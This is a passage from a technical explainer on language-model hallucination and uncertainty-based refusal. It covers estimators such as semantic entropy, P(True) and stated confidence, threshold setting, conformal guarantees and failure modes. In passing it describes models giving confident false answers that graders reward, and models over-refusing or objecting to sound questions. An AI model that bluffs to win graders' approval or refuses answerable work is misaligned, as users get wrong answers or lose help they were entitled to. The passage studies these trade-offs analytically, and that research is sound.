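Cheang and colleagues sorted the original model's hallucinations before they taught it to refuse, so their result is not circular, but they used training instead of an instruction. Kumaran and colleagues did use a prompt, and GPT-4o declined less often when it had given its first answer a high probability, as the argument predicts. But every question had a correct option, so their experiment is evidence about correctness, not about unanswerable questions. Together, the two experiments make the claim plausible for instructions but don't directly establish it.

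### The incentive to guess

Familiarity does not explain every failure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date "if you know". Its three attempts, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, were all wrong. The different dates suggest that no single answer stood out, and in that case we would expect a refusal based on the argument from plausible falsehoods. However, the instruction was mild and did not specify what the model should output if it did not know the date.

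Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, but some facts in that data, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, they predict that the resulting model will give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The exact bound subtracts some error terms and assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data.

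Later training could teach the model to decline in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than declining, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for declining, but perhaps less than for a passable answer containing a hallucination.

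They propose that tests state a confidence target t in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, as in the net score that Artificial Analysis uses. With 75% it costs three (the paper gives two, which does not fit its own formula), and with 90% it costs nine. Under the 90% target, a random guess at a birthday would lose almost nine points on average.

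This proposal is a form of instructed refusal, because the model has to apply the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes the grading fair, because a model can adapt to each threshold rather than to one hidden penalty. They leave open whether existing models can do this.

The incentive may also favour convincing falsehoods over obvious ones, because graders make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may mark a wrong answer as right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in training on human preferences, where people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and the training rewards apparent confidence. If an answer is correct with probability p and a grader accepts a false answer with probability q, the average reward for answering rises from p to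 p + (1 − p)q. A plausible falsehood will usually have a higher q than an absurd one, so training with such a grader would discourage refusal most where the false answer is convincing. This is an inference from how the scoring works, and neither paper tested it.

It is uncertain how much of the problem comes from grading. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Benchmark scores affect models only if developers use them to guide training or choose between versions. There is better evidence that rewards used in training matter. Wang and colleagues sharply increased a model's refusals by giving it a small reward for declining, but this does not show how far public benchmarks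 have shaped the leading models.

Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, agreed that current benchmarks put accuracy above everything else. But she warned, IBM Think reported, that a model that always declines is not very useful either, and that "there are always going to be hallucinations". She wants additional tools that check whether the source material supports a statement. Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable for every model, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions and decline all others. Their view is closer to Soule's than it sounds, since such a system would avoid hallucinations by declining most questions.

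Vempala told IBM Think that developers could also encourage refusals by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction in the first stage of training. He was cautious because researchers do not fully understand why the present method works so well, and the change might make models worse overall.

Better grading would probably help most with guesses like the three birthdays, where each date had a low chance of being right and a penalty for wrong answers would make declining the better choice. It would help less with the Karpathy question if the model overestimated the chance that its answer was right. A model that correctly follows an instruction to answer only above 90% confidence will still give a false answer if it estimates a 95% chance that the answer is right.

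## How is estimated uncertainty turned into a refusal?

To build uncertainty-based refusal, a developer must choose an estimator, which computes the score, and then set the threshold. Some estimators need the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer. Many commercial services do not reveal these, so other estimators work from the text alone.

### Token probabilities

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. For an input x and an answer s made of the tokens s₁, s₂ and so on,

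P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | s₁, x) · P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

The negative logarithm of this product, called the negative log-likelihood, serves as an uncertainty score. It is 0 when every token has a probability of 1 and rises as the tokens become less likely.

Longer answers tend to get worse scores simply because they contain more tokens. Three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.51, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36, even though each token is more probable. Dividing the logarithm of the joint probability by the number of tokens corrects for this, and is equivalent to scoring the two answers at 0.8 and 0.95 per token. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), this correction has had some success in practice but has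 little theoretical justification.

An answer's average log-probability measures how expected its wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, compared right and wrong answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On questions that require combining several facts, the average was −0.128 for right answers and −0.280 for wrong ones, or probabilities of about 88% and 76% per token. With averages this close, many wrong answers could score higher than right ones.

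A related score, predictive entropy, averages the negative log-likelihoods of several sampled answers. It still treats "Costa" and "Our best customer is Costa" as different outputs, so a model can score as uncertain even when its answers differ only in wording.

### The model's judgement of its own answer

The software can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The score, known as P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". This probability is a finer measure than the written reply, because the model would usually write "true" whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99.

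In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the prompt lists several sampled answers, then repeats the most probable one, followed by the question of whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "a". The prompt also contains up to 20 solved examples, so this version needs some questions with known answers.

### Stated confidence

The model can also write its confidence next to its answer, for example "Costa, 80%". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways to prompt for this number. In one, the model reasons first and then gives one answer with one number. In another, it divides 100% among several candidate answers and "None of the above", such as 55% for Costa, 30% for Adler and 15% for neither. The second method makes the model compare alternatives,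 which may reduce overconfidence.

Stated confidence falls between the two methods of refusal. The model generates the number as text, so training and prompt wording can shift it. Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows. But a builder can raise the refusal threshold from 80% to 90% without changing the prompt, and can correct numbers that are consistently too high.

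Software can also infer confidence from words such as "perhaps". In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedging words in answers from Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer is scored as more uncertain than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the chat versions of the models, the count reached only 0.53 on answerable questions, but it could detect about half of the unanswerable ones. Hedging in these old models was therefore a better sign of whether a question was answerable than of whether an answer was correct.

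### Agreement among samples

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer each time the software asks it. If ten answers agree, the model gives that answer a high probability, whereas answers that vary widely mean that it gives no single answer a high probability.

Suppose the shop's system asks the model ten times who the best customer is, and the model names Costa six times, Adler three times and Brandt once. One score is the number of other samples that match the chosen answer, which *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) calls the match count. For Costa, it is five out of nine. Another possible score is the share of all pairs of answers that agree. Of the 45 pairs, 15 agree on Costa and three on Adler, so this score is 40%.

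The software must decide whether two answers match. Comparing them letter by letter fails for anything longer than a name. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, can make "Costa spent 300" and "Costa spent 200" seem nearly the same. An inference model, which is trained to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, is better suited to such differences. Wang and Zhang found that agreement scores generally ranked answers better when they were based on an inference model rather than embeddings.

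Joo and colleagues used only one extra answer per question. They asked each question again, starting the model's reply with words such as "I am not sure but it could be", and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On 1,000 questions, 87.5% of the right answers and 45.2% of the wrong ones stayed the same. Only 346 of the original answers were right, an error rate of 65%. A system that refused whenever the answer changed would have answered about 600 of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

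### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. A 2024 paper by Farquhar, Kuhn and colleagues made it the best-known estimator of this kind.

The computation has three steps. The software samples several answers and groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes

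SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy and found that it works about as well.

For the ten answers that split six, three and one, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

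Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree give 0, the lowest possible value, and ten different answers give ln 10, or about 2.30.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, unlike the match count, which is calculated for a particular answer. If the system delivered "Brandt", the score would still be 0.90. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore doubt that semantic entropy is directly suited to deciding whether to give a particular response. The score is also the same whatever the reason for the disagreement. The model may have named different customers because it lacked information or because "best" is ambiguous, and Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

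A builder who copies the formula from the 2023 paper could get misleading scores. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that it gives every meaning the same weight, however rare, and Tomani and colleagues print the same formula. If each meaning's probability is its share of the answers, the formula would score a nine-to-one split at 1.20 and a five-to-five split at 0.69, making the near-unanimous answers look more uncertain. The correct scores are 0.33 and 0.69.

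Grouping the answers also requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a language model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. These answers were compatible, but the software put them into different groups and flagged the question as uncertain.

### The test of semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and six open models that are now dated, which made 30 combinations. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and generated one more at a low-randomness setting, which they graded as right or wrong. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations was:

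| Estimator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.687 |

Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, and the other estimators did so about 69% to 70% of the time. The probe, which read the model's final internal state, did worse when the researchers trained and tested it on different sets of questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so its disadvantage might be smaller in current models.

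The researchers limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked for the target of a cancer drug, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is 0 and the system lets the answer through. The test also counted these consistent errors against semantic entropy, so the result suggests that a large part of these models' mistakes were arbitrary.

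The choice of questions also limits the result. The researchers left out the passages that normally accompany some of the question sets, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. They also used a version of one set without its unanswerable questions. The test therefore measured whether the score detects wrong answers given from memory, not whether it detects questions that can't be answered.

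Farquhar and colleagues adapted the method to longer texts by splitting them into single claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer, and the software measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this approach detected false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

### Results on newer models

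Wang and Zhang compared 24 estimators that need only the text of the answers, on four models from 2025. The table shows the AUROC of four of them, averaged over three sets of 500 questions with free-text answers. "One number" and "several candidates" are the two forms of stated confidence described above. For the last column, the software repeated the second form five times, grouped the answers by meaning and averaged the stated confidence.

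| Model | Semantic entropy (five samples) | One number | Several candidates | Several candidates, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy performs about as well as it did in 2024, but it no longer has a clear lead. Confidence stated in a single reply that lists several candidate answers matches it on average and beats it by ten points on GPT-5-mini. One possible reason is that five samples can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so discrete semantic entropy gives many questions the same score, while stated confidence can separate them. Other agreement scores performed slightly better than semantic entropy, averaging up to 0.78, so the choice of formula also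 matters.

The ranking of estimators also depends on the task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 estimators on trivia, mathematics and programming. Two agreement scores did best overall, but results varied with the task and with whether the models wrote out their reasoning. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for long answers to questions about images, estimators based on the meaning of several samples did best, while stated confidence performed close to chance. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token probabilities in models that process audio, though the order was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. A builder therefore cannot choose an estimator from a published ranking without testing it on the system's own questions.

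### From costs to a refusal rule

Suppose first that the score is the actual probability p that the answer is right. Let an error cost c_e and a refusal cost c_r, both measured relative to a right answer, which costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p) · c_e on average, and refusing costs c_r. Answering is cheaper when

(1 − p) · c_e < c_r

which is the same as

p > 1 − c_r / c_e

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, the system should answer only when p, the estimated probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.9. At p = 0.95, the average penalty for answering is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for refusing. At p = 0.85, it is 1.5, so refusing is better. If the penalty for a refusal is as large as the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer.

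The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed is a case of this rule. It sets a confidence target t, and compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1/(1 − t) times as many points as a refusal.

The hard part in practice is quantifying the harm from refusals and errors. For the shop, a refusal might mean that an employee spends ten minutes adding up the orders by hand. The harm from an error depends on what the employee does with the wrong total, which may vary greatly between questions.

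### Setting the threshold on labelled questions

A semantic entropy of 0.90 is not a probability, so the builder cannot compare it with 0.9. Instead, the builder collects questions with known answers, runs the system on them and looks at how often it is right at each level of the score. Here are invented results for 200 questions, with costs of 10 and 1:

| Semantic entropy | Questions | Right | Wrong | Total cost if the system answers up to this level |
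|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 140 |
| Above 0, up to 0.55 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 130 |
| Above 0.55, up to 1.00 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 190 |
| Above 1.00 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 340 |

The total penalty is lowest when the system answers up to an entropy of 0.55. It makes seven errors, for a penalty of 70, and refuses 60 questions, for a penalty of 60. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 5%. Answering only when the chance of being right is above 90% leads to the same threshold, because 92.5% of the answers in the second row are right, but only 70% of those in the third. The system would refuse a question whose samples split six, three and one.

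The second row has only 40 questions, so the evidence for answering them is weak. Three errors out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 80% to 98%, so a different set of 40 questions could easily have moved the threshold. More labelled questions near the threshold would help most.

Labelled questions can also reveal an estimator that works backwards. Cherif (2026) found in *HalluScan* that, in four small open models, semantic entropy tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With 50 questions per subject area, this is weak evidence about small models in general, but a system that refused when entropy was high would have tended to refuse the questions these models answered correctly.

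Tomani and colleagues tested a threshold with the Llama 2 chat model, which answered 84.4% of trivia questions correctly. When it refused the 25% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 92.6%. Per 100 questions, the refusals prevented about ten wrong answers and withheld about 15 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a refusal.

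### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is calibrated if confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A score can have either property without the other. If every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the ranking is perfect but the score is not calibrated. In the table above, 166 of the 200 answers are right, so a score of 0.83 for every question would be calibrated on average, but the system could not use it to choose which questions to refuse.

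AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, not how closely the scores match accuracy. In Wang and Zhang's results, Qwen3-30B got 35% of a set of difficult questions right when it gave one answer with one confidence score. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 58 percentage points. If the stated confidence was too high throughout, it averaged about 93%. A builder who took these scores at face value and set the refusal threshold at 90% would probably have let most of the wrong answers through. The AUROC was still 0.71, so the scores did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

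A system can correct poor calibration by using labelled questions to replace each score with the accuracy observed at that level. In the invented table, an entropy of 0.33 would become a 92.5% probability of being correct. If this conversion preserves the order of the scores, it cannot correct a bad ranking.

If all errors are equally harmful, the builder needs only a good ranking of answers by how likely they are to be correct, and one threshold below which the system refuses. Calibrated probabilities become useful when errors are more harmful on some questions than on others. The builder could then require a 90% probability of being correct for a figure that goes into a tax return and 50% for one that an employee is just curious about, without collecting a separate set of labelled questions to set each threshold.

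### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that kept errors below 5% on the labelled questions may not do so on new ones, because the builder chose it to fit the labelled set. Conformal methods add a margin that allows for this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply one to refusal. For n labelled questions and a target α, their rule picks the least strict threshold at which the number of wrong answers k satisfies

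(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 questions, a 5% target allows at most nine wrong answers, rather than ten (5% of 200). In the invented table, answering only the questions with an entropy of 0.55 or less gives seven wrong answers, which is within the limit, but raising the cutoff to 1.00 gives 16, which is over it.

The guarantee is that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, for any model and any score. With a poor score, the system refuses more questions to stay within this limit.

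The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Questions drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. If the shop collects its labelled questions in January and employees ask about different things in June, the guarantee no longer applies.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. It does not apply to selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% target, even though a quarter of its answers are wrong. The method relies on a stricter threshold never increasing the number of wrong answers. A stricter threshold can still increase selective risk, because it may remove mostly right answers.

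The 5% is also an average over all the sets of labelled questions the builder might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. A builder who wants 95% certainty that the chosen threshold meets the target needs a larger margin. The paper's simplest margin for n labelled questions is √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 8.7 percentage points for 200 questions, more than the 5% target itself, and 1.9 points for 4,000. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe tighter margins for losses that are either 0 or 1.

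The guarantee is only as reliable as the grading of the labelled answers. When the researchers checked 100 long answers by hand, they found that a common measure of word overlap had misgraded 45 of them. They switched to a language model as the grader and adjusted it until it made four errors in 100. They calculated that the measured error rate could still be up to five percentage points below the true rate, which equals the entire limit in the shop's example.

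## When does the uncertainty estimate mislead?

A refusal threshold can let a wrong answer through when the model gives that answer consistently, and it can block a right answer when the model's samples differ for a harmless reason.

Suppose the shop's system refuses whenever semantic entropy exceeds 0.55. An employee asks which customers are most satisfied, and the model names Costa in all ten samples. The entropy is 0, so the employee gets an answer that the table cannot support. Another employee asks for the name of a customer who ordered in April. Adler and Costa are both correct answers, and the model names each in five of the ten samples. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, so the system refuses even though every sample was correct.

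Some of these failures would affect almost any uncertainty score. Others affect only one kind of score, or come from a threshold that the builder chose using the wrong questions, and those are easier to fix.

### False answers that survive resampling

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reward stages that follow the first training on text. They measured confidence as the length-corrected probability of the answer, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if it scored at least 0.95. Each model made between 38 and 104 confident errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, 10 to 35 times as many.

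Confident right answers became more common too, though less steeply. In an 8B model from the Tülu 3 family, a system that answered only at a confidence of 0.95 or more would have had these results:

| Version of the model | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| First training only | 7% | 4% |
| After training on example replies | 14% | 8% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse replies | 24% | 12% |
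| After rewards for correct results | 28% | 13% |

A builder who tested this threshold on the first version would expect 4% of the delivered answers to be wrong, but 13% of the last version's would be wrong. Raising the threshold helps only a little. Post-trained Mistral-7B got 74.6% of its answers above 0.95 right, and refusing the least confident 30% of them raised this to only 79.1%. Before post-training, 96% of the answers above 0.95 were right, though fewer answers scored that high. Post-training therefore inflated the scores and also made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones near the top of the scale.

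The researchers then took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question. They report that 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. "Persisted" probably means that the error recurred in at least five samplings, which is how the paper defines a rigid error elsewhere. It cannot mean that all ten samples repeated the error, because the average entropy of Mistral's samples was 0.78. If 68.4% of the errors had an entropy of 0, the rest would need to average 2.47, which is more than the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. Even so, a score based on agreement will rate a false answer as reliable if it recurs in most samples.

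Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident errors with 500 confident correct answers from each model to measure the effect on error detection. Final-layer entropy in this table measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, even when one token gets nearly all of it.

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
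| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement did about as well as guessing, but there are two reasons to doubt the exact figures. In another test with 500 errors per model, the researchers kept only errors that recurred across samples. If they used the same errors here, agreement would inevitably do badly. The table also shows agreement catching 95% of Qwen's errors with no false alarms. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.95, so the two figures cannot both be right.

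The test also included only answers that scored 0.95 or more, which left out the errors that are easiest to catch. Across all the questions, that threshold would have stopped 89% of post-trained Mistral-7B's wrong answers, but also 55% of its right ones. In the five post-trained models, only 5% to 16% of all errors were confident. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.51 for semantic entropy on post-trained models, compared with 0.78 on the originals. The 0.51 probably covers only the confident answers, because otherwise it would conflict with Wang and Zhang's much higher figures on newer post-trained models.

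The result is therefore evidence mainly against using agreement among samples to estimate uncertainty, and mainly on the hard errors that remain. Scores based on the model's probabilities still provide some signal on these errors, and hidden-state probes may provide more. A probe reached 0.80 on confident answers from a Mistral-7B model that the researchers had given ten more rounds of preference training.

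### Common misconceptions

A model can learn a false belief from text in which people repeat it. The 817 questions in TruthfulQA target such misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare how well several scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 and P(True) 0.64, while a probe trained on other TruthfulQA questions reached 0.94. Across four models, two of them versions of the very old GPT-2, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.55 to 0.60.

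Cho and colleagues' explanation is plausible. If a model gives a high probability to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a score derived from its output measures the model's confidence in that wrong answer. More samples would not help, because they come from the same probabilities.

However, the comparison is unfair to semantic entropy. The researchers gave each model a question and a right or wrong answer from the dataset, instead of letting it write its own answer. Semantic entropy normally scores the question and not the answer, so it would reach 0.5 in this test regardless of the model's knowledge. The 0.58 is therefore weak evidence about how often a model's own misconceptions would get past the threshold.

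P(True) is a fairer comparison because it scores a particular answer. On Qwen2-7B, it reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets covering science, common sense and fact checking, about as good as a classifier that read the model's activations. The output scores fail on questions chosen because people tend to get them wrong. This matters more for a builder whose users ask about health myths than for one whose users ask about orders in a table.

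### Errors that disappear under another prompt

A misconception is an error about something the model never learned correctly, but models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models trivia questions and questions from real web searches. They generated six answers to each question and counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right. They then asked the known questions again, preceded by different text, such as an instruction to be truthful or a hesitant request for help.

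The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. Some of these errors may be due to chance. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time would still get it right six times out of six about 74% of the time, so the "known" questions include some that the models don't always get right.

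A second experiment supports the claim that the models had the knowledge. The researchers shifted the models' activations in a direction that separates right answers from hallucinations. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

Simhi and colleagues classed 9% to 43% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew as highly certain. An uncertainty threshold would miss these errors. This is a serious problem for any score computed from a single prompt, because the prompt itself can push the model towards a wrong answer and make it confident in that answer.

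Varying the prompt is a possible remedy because it can reveal disagreement that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. When the researchers compared errors under two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the questions answered wrongly under at least one were answered wrongly under both. Suppose a model names the Arctic fox in five samples under one prompt and the polar bear in five under another. The entropy is 0 within each prompt but 0.69 across all ten answers.

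Varying the prompt has two limits. The high-certainty errors were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations, so varying the prompt will help least with the errors that most need detecting. It can also cause a false refusal by producing a wrong answer alongside a right one that the system might otherwise have delivered. Joo and colleagues varied the prompt by adding an expression of doubt, and almost half of the wrong answers persisted.

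### Confidence and answerability

The errors discussed so far were wrong answers to answerable questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence also detects unanswerable questions. He used five small models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and gave most of them 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset.

For each question, he recorded how probable the model's answer was and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. He also recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the question, before it began to answer. From the activations he trained a probe that scores answerability. On Gemma 2 2B, the average scores were as follows, where 0 is the average over all questions and 1 is one standard deviation:

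| Kind of question and answer | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from everything else, but it barely separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The answerability score is far lower for unanswerable questions than for the rest, but it is nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The other four models had much the same pattern.

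Wagner tested whether the training labels had produced this pattern, since they had taught the probe to treat right and wrong answers alike. When retrained without the wrongly answered questions, the probe still grouped those questions with the answerable ones.

To make the comparison with the activation probe fair, he also trained small classifiers on the confidence scores. Across the five models, these classifiers detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. The probe detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

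Those last figures make the probe look better than it is. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are often philosophical, and a classifier given only the set of words in each question reached 0.87. Most of the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions could therefore be detected from vocabulary alone.

A harder test used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. In the shop, such a question might be "Why did Costa spend less in April than in March?", although Costa ordered nothing in March. Wagner took 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without:

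| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the confidence scores | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.69–0.73 |

(The paper's conclusion gives 0.50 to 0.54 for the first row, which omits the largest model's 0.58.) The models evidently answered questions with a false premise about as fluently as sound ones. The probe did better than any output score, but by much less than on SelfAware.

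These results count against the common practice of refusing when the answer's own probability is low. They may not extend to semantic entropy, which Wagner did not test. A model might accept a false premise in every sample but give a different explanation each time, which would make the entropy high. Confidence can also sometimes identify unanswerable questions. When he asked Gemma about invented countries, its confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it did not recognise. On SelfAware, asking the model whether it could answer gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B.

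Weak detection of false premises also affects how a model follows an instruction. Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. He then used the probe to select 35% of the questions and gave the instruction only with those. Objections fell to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With equal numbers of false premises and sound questions, the share of objections that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. This gain is useful but smaller than the tripling the paper claims. A justified objection can also give the wrong correction. When every question got the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false premises.

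### One threshold or two

If confidence tracks correctness and another score tracks answerability, a system can use both. Wagner replaced the abstract terms in Wen and colleagues' rule with measured scores, so the system answered only when each score reached its own threshold.

A single confidence threshold works poorly here because unanswerable questions and wrong answers get similar scores. To stop enough unanswerable questions, the builder has to raise the threshold until it also blocks many right answers. A single answerability threshold blocks too few wrong answers, because it lets through most answerable questions, including those the model gets wrong.

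Wagner set two limits. The system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and deliver at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. He chose the thresholds on one set of questions, used a second set to check with 90% certainty that both limits held, and measured the results on a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four rules he compared met the limits, but they delivered different numbers of right answers:

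| Rule | Right answers delivered, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5 |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 |
| Both thresholds | 12 |
| Learned combination of the two scores | 13 |

The two-threshold rule gave more than twice as many right answers as a confidence threshold alone, but the difference is only seven questions, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger. The rule met both limits on only two of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. When the whole procedure was repeated on Llama with 100 random splits of the questions, the rule met both limits 68 times. A limit that allows half of the wrong answers through is also very lenient, and the sets were too small to support a stricter one.

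The learned combination did slightly better on Llama, so the experiment favours using two signals over one, but it does not favour two separate thresholds over a formula that merges the signals. In practice, though, separate thresholds let a builder limit each kind of error on its own and show which score caused a refusal. In the shop, the software could tell one employee that the question does not fit the table and another that the model's query may be wrong.

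### Questions with several right answers

False refusals have received less attention than false answers, although they follow directly from how some scores work. The request for a customer who ordered in April has two right answers, and a model that knows both may give each a probability of about 50%. The token probabilities are low, the samples disagree and the semantic entropy is high, so all three scores indicate uncertainty. A request for the date of any order in the table has four right answers, so the semantic entropy could reach ln 4, or 1.39.

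When answers split evenly between two customers, the entropy is the same whether the model is guessing or "best" is ambiguous. The April request gives the same entropy too, so no threshold can separate the three cases. But the system should deliver either answer to the April request, refuse when the model is guessing, and ask the employee what "best" means when it is ambiguous. SQL queries that are equivalent but written differently can cause a similar false alarm.

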